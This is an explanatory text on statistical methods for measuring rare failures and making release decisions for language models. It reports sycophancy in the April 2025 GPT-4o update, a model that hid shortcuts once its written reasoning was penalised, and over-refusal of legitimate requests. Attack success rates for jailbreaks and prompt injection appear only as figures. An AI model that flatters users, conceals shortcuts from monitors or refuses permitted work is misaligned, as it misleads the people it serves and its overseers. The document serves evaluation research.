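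### Failure probabilities of individual prompts

The *per-prompt failure probability*, pᵢ, is the probability that one answer to prompt i shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the mean of these probabilities. As with accuracy scores, very different patterns can give the same rate. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 answers, or that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do.

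With one answer to each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%, whether the model fails rarely on every prompt or its failures are concentrated in a few prompts. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the chance is still 63% if the model fails rarely on every prompt, but only about 10% if the failures are concentrated, because the 100 prompts will probably not include a bad one. An evaluator looking for failures should therefore spread a fixed budget over as many prompts as possible.

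How failures are spread across prompts affects what a developer can do about them. If a few prompts always fail, the developer can look for those prompts and fix them, but until then anyone who sends one gets a failure. If every prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is no single prompt to fix, and anyone who sends the same request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

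A model's errors can be concentrated in a narrow set of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about making coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water included exactly one cup of water, which the model unnecessarily converted into teaspoons. An average over all versions would show a low error rate for both models but would not reveal the cause of the errors.

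*The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied refusals by comparing single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer gave a different verdict on 7.5% of prompts, and using three answers reduced this to 5%. A majority verdict misses rare failures, though, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer in one run out of 20 still counts as safe.

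### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use per-prompt probabilities from a small test to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. They forecast three quantities for n future prompts:

- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of the n failure probabilities.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
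- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer, or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each prompt is low. If a model answers a million prompts once each, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The forecast uses only the ten largest probabilities in the test. It converts each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line:

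log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, this relationship becomes approximately straight among the highest scores.

Along such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the line continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

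Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make each forecast and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

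The extrapolation's average error in the worst-query risk was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

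The line depends on ten values, so it can change a lot from one test set to another. A single forecast of the behaviour frequency was off by a factor of about 6 on average. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4, but a developer usually has only one test set. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 requests also reduced the average error in the worst-query risk by 0.68 powers of ten.

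Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful text, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but a model could give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers per request, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would have a failure probability above 50%. The test requests and the later ones always came from the same generator, so the results don't show how well the forecasts would work if users changed what they asked. The forecasts also have no confidence intervals.

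### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to each of five small open models, 10,000 times per request, and had a judge model score the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

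| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answers came from always picking the most likely token, while the 10,000 came from random sampling at temperature 1. This difference could account for part of the increase, but the share kept rising as the number of sampled answers grew.

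Angell and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. In the single-answer test, each model gave harmful answers to five requests.

The shares after 10,000 answers are a form of pass@k, and they don't show how often harmful answers occur. A request that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that gets 5,000. The per-prompt probabilities do show this, but each applies only to one exact wording. Rewording a request in ordinary ways could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude.

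### Importance sampling

Kim and colleagues calculate that it takes 10 million ordinary samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then correcting the estimate for the change.

Let p(x) be the probability of x under the distribution of interest, q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) a score that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

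Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q in which each failure has a weight of p(x)/q(x). With k draws, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1% of mathematics questions contain a fraction that makes a model fail 10% of the time, and the model never fails on the others. The true failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 questions contains about one failure, and the standard error is as large as the failure rate. If the evaluator instead draws half of the 1,000 questions from the difficult 1%, those questions are 50 times as common in the sample as in the full set, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50. The sample then contains about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × (1/50) / 1,000, or 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.014 percentage points, and random sampling would need about 50 times as many questions to match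 that.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the model also fails on one in 10,000 of the other questions, each of those failures has a weight of nearly 2, and the saving drops from about 50-fold to 5-fold. If the altered distribution leaves out some kind of failure completely, the estimate is too low, and the standard error does not reflect the missing failures.

Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which numbers to draw more often. For one combination of model and problem, this matched the precision of ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer runs. The reduction was much smaller for others. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem, it was about 4-fold when the final answer was a majority vote over 4 attempts and 16-fold when it was a vote over 16, since voting removes random errors and leaves those concentrated on particular numbers. Two models that were more than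 99.9% accurate on that problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. To reduce computation, the experiments drew on stored answers instead of running the models again. They also left out combinations where failures were too rare to check, so they are not direct evidence about failure rates as low as the 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" implies.

Angell and colleagues applied the formula to answers instead of questions, so x is a complete answer and the weight is its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the altered distribution. The method requires access to the model's parameters. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

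That comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers. Direct estimates are also imprecise at low rates, since 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

### Judge errors at low rates

If 0.01% of answers are failures, a judge that finds every failure but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers will flag 0.11% of all answers. Ten of every eleven flagged answers will be harmless.

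False alarms matter even more when the evaluator counts requests with at least one flagged answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 answers per request, 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. If the false alarm rate was the same for both models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%. However, a judge's error rate can differ between models, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation.

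People can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged answer. This is practical when the flagged rate is low. At 0.11% of 100,000 answers, there are 110 to read. Missed failures are much harder to find. If people read 1,000 unflagged answers and find no failures, the missed rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

### The mean of the worst answers

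A failure rate counts every failure equally, however severe it is. If the judge scores severity on a scale, an evaluator can also report the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the mean score of the worst few per cent of answers. The 95% CVaR is the mean over the worst 5%.

Suppose a judge rates 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The first model gets a 1 on 60 answers and a 0 on the other 40. The second gets a 0 on 90 answers, a 4 on five, and 10, 10, 8, 6 and 6 on the last five. Both models average 0.6, but the 95% CVaR is 1 for the first and 8 for the second.

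*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The 95% CVaR is the average combined score over the worst prompts, about 45 of them. It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their results support this only weakly. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean swaps only one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The means also differ more in relative terms, with the highest about 14 times the lowest, compared with 5 times for CVaR. The paper gives gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's chat model as an example of a reversed decision, but both measures put them in the same order. CVaR might be more informative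 for models with similar averages, such as the two in the example that average 0.6.

The results also depend on the severity scale. SHARP converts each harm score h, which lies between 0 and 1, to −log(1 − h) and adds the results for the four categories. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 in one category therefore adds as much to the total as moving from 0 to 0.9. Judges can't reliably make such fine distinctions near the top of the scale, yet these strongly affect the mean of the worst answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CVaR of 10 of the 11 models lies between 0.96 and 1.

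Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Leaving out either one changed the order of about 3 of the 55 pairs of models, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on any one judge. Errors that all three judges share would still affect it.

Estimates of CVaR are less precise than estimates of the mean because they depend on fewer answers. In SHARP, the 95% intervals for CVaR were 3 to 13 times as wide as those for the mean. Llama 3.1 405B had a mean of 2.15, with an interval from 2.00 to 2.31, and a CVaR of 8.40, with an interval from 6.89 to 10.17. These intervals come from the bootstrap, which resamples the test's prompts and so can't include a prompt worse than the worst one in the test.

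Each model also answered each prompt only once, so its 45 worst scores reflect bad luck and judge error as well as difficult prompts. As with the winner's curse, scoring new answers to those prompts would give a less biased estimate of how badly the model handles them.

### The probability of exceeding a severity threshold

Another tail measure is the probability that severity exceeds a chosen threshold, which doesn't require averaging severity scores. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability for wasteful output, namely extremely long or extremely repetitive answers. A program can measure length and repetition, so the estimates are free of judge error.

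RareTrap divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that the longest 10% of answers exceed. It then tries variations of the prompts that gave those answers, keeps only the variations whose answers also exceed that length, and finds the length that the longest 10% of the new answers exceed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last group reached the target of 6,000. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. This took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would be expected to produce less than one such answer.

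Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four settings. In each, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and the results depend heavily on which distribution the evaluator chooses. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.9% from another. Phi-4-reasoning did so on all 200 prompts from each of two distributions, which would make it unusable if people typed such prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

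## Deciding on a release from averages

A developer's case for releasing a new model may depend on showing that it is better than the current one, that it is not worse by more than a stated margin, or that its rate of some behaviour is below a limit. Scores can support the third claim without supporting the first two, so the developer should decide which claim the release depends on before looking at the results.

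### The test for each claim

Suppose the score records something undesirable, such as refusing a harmless request. If δ̂ is the new model's rate minus the current model's and SE is the paired standard error, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true difference is

U = δ̂ + 1.645 × SE

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the whole 5% chance of error is on one side.

| Claim | Condition | Likely result if the test is too small |
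|---|---|---|
| The new model is better | U is below 0 | No claim of improvement |
| It is not worse by more than a margin Δ | U is below Δ | No release |
| Its rate is below a limit L | The upper bound on its own rate is below L | No release |

The second test is a *non-inferiority test*. Medical researchers use it when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and only has to be nearly as effective.

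Under each test, a model for which the claim is false has at most about a 5% chance of passing, and users bear the consequences of that error. The developer risks holding back a model that is good enough, and can reduce that risk by running more items. But if a developer releases every model that isn't *significantly worse* than the current one, a test that is too small leads to release, and users bear the risk created by the small sample.

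### A variant that refuses slightly more often

Suppose a developer gives the same 2,000 harmless prompts to the current model and a new variant. On 80 of the prompts (4%), one model refuses and the other doesn't. The variant is the one that refuses in 43 of these cases and the current model in the other 37, so the variant's refusal rate is 0.3 percentage points higher. The standard error of this difference is √((0.04 − 0.003²)/2000), or 0.45 points, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.58.

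The difference is far from significant, but the upper bound U is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.447, or 1.04 points, so the variant narrowly fails a 1-point margin. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 1.2 points, so the data are compatible both with no change and with an increase that the developer had decided not to accept.

A test can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety. If the variant refused 1 percentage point more often, a test of this size would miss the difference about 39% of the time. With 200 prompts, that would happen about 90% of the time, so a developer who relied on "no significant difference" could get a bad variant approved by testing it on fewer prompts.

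The opposite can happen in a large test. With 20,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.58 points. The variant's increase in refusals would be statistically significant but still within the 1-point margin.

For an 80% chance of passing, the number of prompts needed is roughly

n = 6.18 × d / (Δ − δ)²

where d is the share of discordant prompts, δ is the true difference and 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)². If the two models are equally good, this gives about 2,470 prompts. If the variant is truly 0.3 points worse, it gives about 5,050. As in any test of this kind, the developer should choose the number in advance.

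The third claim is only about the variant's own refusal rate. If both models also refuse another 17 prompts, the variant refuses 60 in all, or 3.0%, with an upper bound of 3.7%. The variant would meet a 4% limit despite failing the 1-point margin. If a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives the upper bound.

Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. The current model refuses 2.7% of the prompts, so a 1-point margin lets the rate rise by more than a third, which users may or may not tolerate. Margins can also add up over successive releases. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If each of five updates may be 1 point worse than the last, the final model can be 5 points worse than the original. Comparing each update with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous update,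 prevents this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

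The averages had generally looked good before the launch. OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the update.

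Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. No test in the release process measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive signals from users and launched the model.

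OpenAI therefore had evidence that users liked the update, but no evidence that sycophancy had stayed within any margin. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Ratings were also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, and a model trained to earn good ratings will tend to get them whether or not its answers are better for the user. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

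Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Testing changes separately can't rule out harm from combining them, even if their effects only add up. If three changes each raise the rate of a harmful behavior by 0.8 points, each passes a test that allows a 1-point increase, but together they raise the rate by 2.4 points.

OpenAI concluded afterwards that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But the company doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings are. A developer can use these warnings without giving every tester a veto by turning each concern into a test. A few hundred prompts in which users seek approval for bad plans would probably have revealed a change this noticeable.

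The company promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It later published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, a kind of measurement the April release lacked.

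### What recent system cards report

System cards from the second half of 2026 vary in how much they help a reader check such claims. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5's refusal rate on election prompts is one of the more useful entries because it comes with a margin of error. The summary of the same card describes Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5's but "within error bars", which has the same weakness as "not significant". In July, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 5 as performing "comparably" to Opus 4.8 on its safety tests, a claim that a reader can judge only with a margin of error.

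OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% intervals for refusals on a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also covers attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. With 1,810 attacks and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are averages over the behaviours that attackers tried to cause, so their precision depends on the number of behaviours. The text gives neither that number nor an interval. On requests that combine text and images, OpenAI dismisses a decline in one category because "the regression on hate is not statistically significant", but the text gives no upper bound on the decline.

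Several of OpenAI's tests use prompts on which earlier models did badly. The company warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, but choosing them can also favour the new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of prompts, and they share half of those failures. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%. A sample chosen without regard to either model's failures avoids this problem. OpenAI's simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks is closer to such a sample. In it, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

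The card also contained a kind of error that intervals don't account for. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had configured the evaluation incorrectly.

Numerical rules fixed beforehand are harder to find. Anthropic associates a range of scores on simulated influence campaigns with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within that range, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible. But if high scores are inconclusive, the test could never have shown that the model had reached the threshold, even though a low score might have counted as reassurance.

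Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a related objection to Anthropic's November card. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The sample is also small, and even if the participants' answers were independent, the Wilson interval for 13 of 16 would run from 57% to 93%.

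Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical capability levels, the levels of ability that Google defines for severe risks. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. The value of this finding depends on how large an acceleration the evidence cannot rule out. The card for a smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers readers to the previous model's card for the approach to safety evaluation.

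Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also describes a misleading improvement, in which a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A release rule based on the first figure would have favoured the change.

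NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary, so it doesn't require developers to publish margins or decision rules.

### Trading one average against another

Changes that make a model refuse more harmful requests often make it refuse more harmless ones too. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused too many legitimate ones. By contrast, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

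Safeguards outside the model can also lower its scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

A release rule can allow for such trades by requiring improvement on the behaviour the update is meant to fix and non-inferiority on those it might damage. If the model must pass every test, the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a model unacceptable on any one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that measure. However, good models also fail more often under this rule. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all, so each test needs a large sample.

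### Groups that lose while the mean improves

OpenAI tested Astra as an agent in realistic workplace software, with and without a policy that told it when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy lowered the overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. Data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, and service disruption from 0.0% to 0.3%. The rise in service disruption could be a single failure in about 300 tasks. Both increases are small enough to be noise, but the lower overall rate is not evidence that they are noise.

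Particular users can be harmed in the same way. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models on its safety tests overall, but did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this, though people who use the models through other products may not get that prompt.

Suppose an update lowers the rate of bad answers from 5% to 4% for nine tenths of users and raises it from 5% to 9% for the rest. The overall rate falls to 4.5%. A test with 2,000 representative prompts includes only 200 from the smaller group. If only one of the two versions gives a bad answer on 10% of those, the test has about a 44% chance of detecting the 4-point increase. An 80% chance requires about 480 prompts from that group, so the developer has to oversample it.

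The more groups a developer checks for losses, the more false alarms it should expect. It can decide in advance how large a loss to accept in the few groups where errors would do the most harm, and retest any other apparent losses on new prompts.

The mean also hides differences in severity. Princeton University researchers told NIST that a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with more frequent but harmless failures. They also argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks but too low for one that acts alone. Aviation sets separate reliability targets for failures with different consequences, and a model developer could set a much lower maximum rate for deleting a customer's data than for formatting a table badly.

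### Staged release and monitoring

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the new model to a small share of users and expands access if the results are acceptable. This provides a sample of real use and limits the harm from a mistake. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the episode. A first stage of 1% would have reached about 5 million of them.

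Detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 6%, with 80% power, takes about 8,200 independent conversations with each version. A heavily used model reaches that number quickly, but the developer still has to decide to measure sycophancy. The A/B test for GPT-4o was in effect a first stage of release, and it didn't catch the sycophancy because OpenAI was tracking user approval instead.

The developer should decide beforehand which result would stop the expansion. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, but that is reasonable to accept here because a false alarm usually only delays the release. Staging is much less useful for harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence, or that nobody can reverse. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

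OpenAI first restricted internal use of Astra, then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It now uses tools to monitor all external use for misaligned behaviour. Experience after release can also justify looser rules. Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

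### Weighing expected costs

Significance tests normally use the same 5% threshold however harmful the errors would be. In 1999, the health economist Karl Claxton argued that significance is irrelevant to choosing between treatments. On this view, a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected outcome and decide separately whether more research is worth its cost. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states some of its main claims in terms of expected outcomes, such as "expected harm from known misalignment is low".

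Suppose the variant that refuses 0.3 percentage points more often also gives harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests instead of 2.0%, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. If the test rates hold in real use, each million requests will produce about 3,000 more wrongful refusals and 5 fewer harmful answers. The variant is worth releasing if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding about 600 wrongful refusals, a threshold that does not depend on the p-value of 0.58.

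A margin also implies how many extra refusals a developer will accept to prevent one harmful answer. Accepting up to 1 point more refusals for the same benefit means accepting up to about 10,000 refusals to prevent 5 harmful answers, or 2,000 for each. A developer who thinks this is too many should choose a smaller margin.

Uncertainty still matters in deciding whether to test further. Suppose the developer would accept 1,000 extra refusals to prevent one harmful answer, and treats the reduction in harmful answers as known. The variant is then worth releasing if it raises the refusal rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The estimated increase of 0.3 points favours release, but with a flat prior there is about a 33% chance that the true increase is above 0.5. Knowing the true increase before deciding would avoid the equivalent of about 960 refusals per million requests on average. For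 a product with billions of requests, that would easily justify running several thousand more prompts.

The main objection is that someone has to decide how much weight each kind of error gets. A developer loses customers through wrongful refusals, while other people may suffer from the harmful answers, so its own losses are a poor guide to the total. The developer could also adjust the weights after seeing the results. This is harder to do unnoticed if it calculates expected losses before the test and publishes the margins and limits that follow from them.

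Expected loss is least helpful for catastrophes, because it multiplies an enormous loss by a probability that testing can barely constrain. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.2% or 0.0002%, and the expected loss differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two. Setting a strict limit on the upper bound of the failure rate avoids guessing the probability, though it may require more tests than anyone can run.
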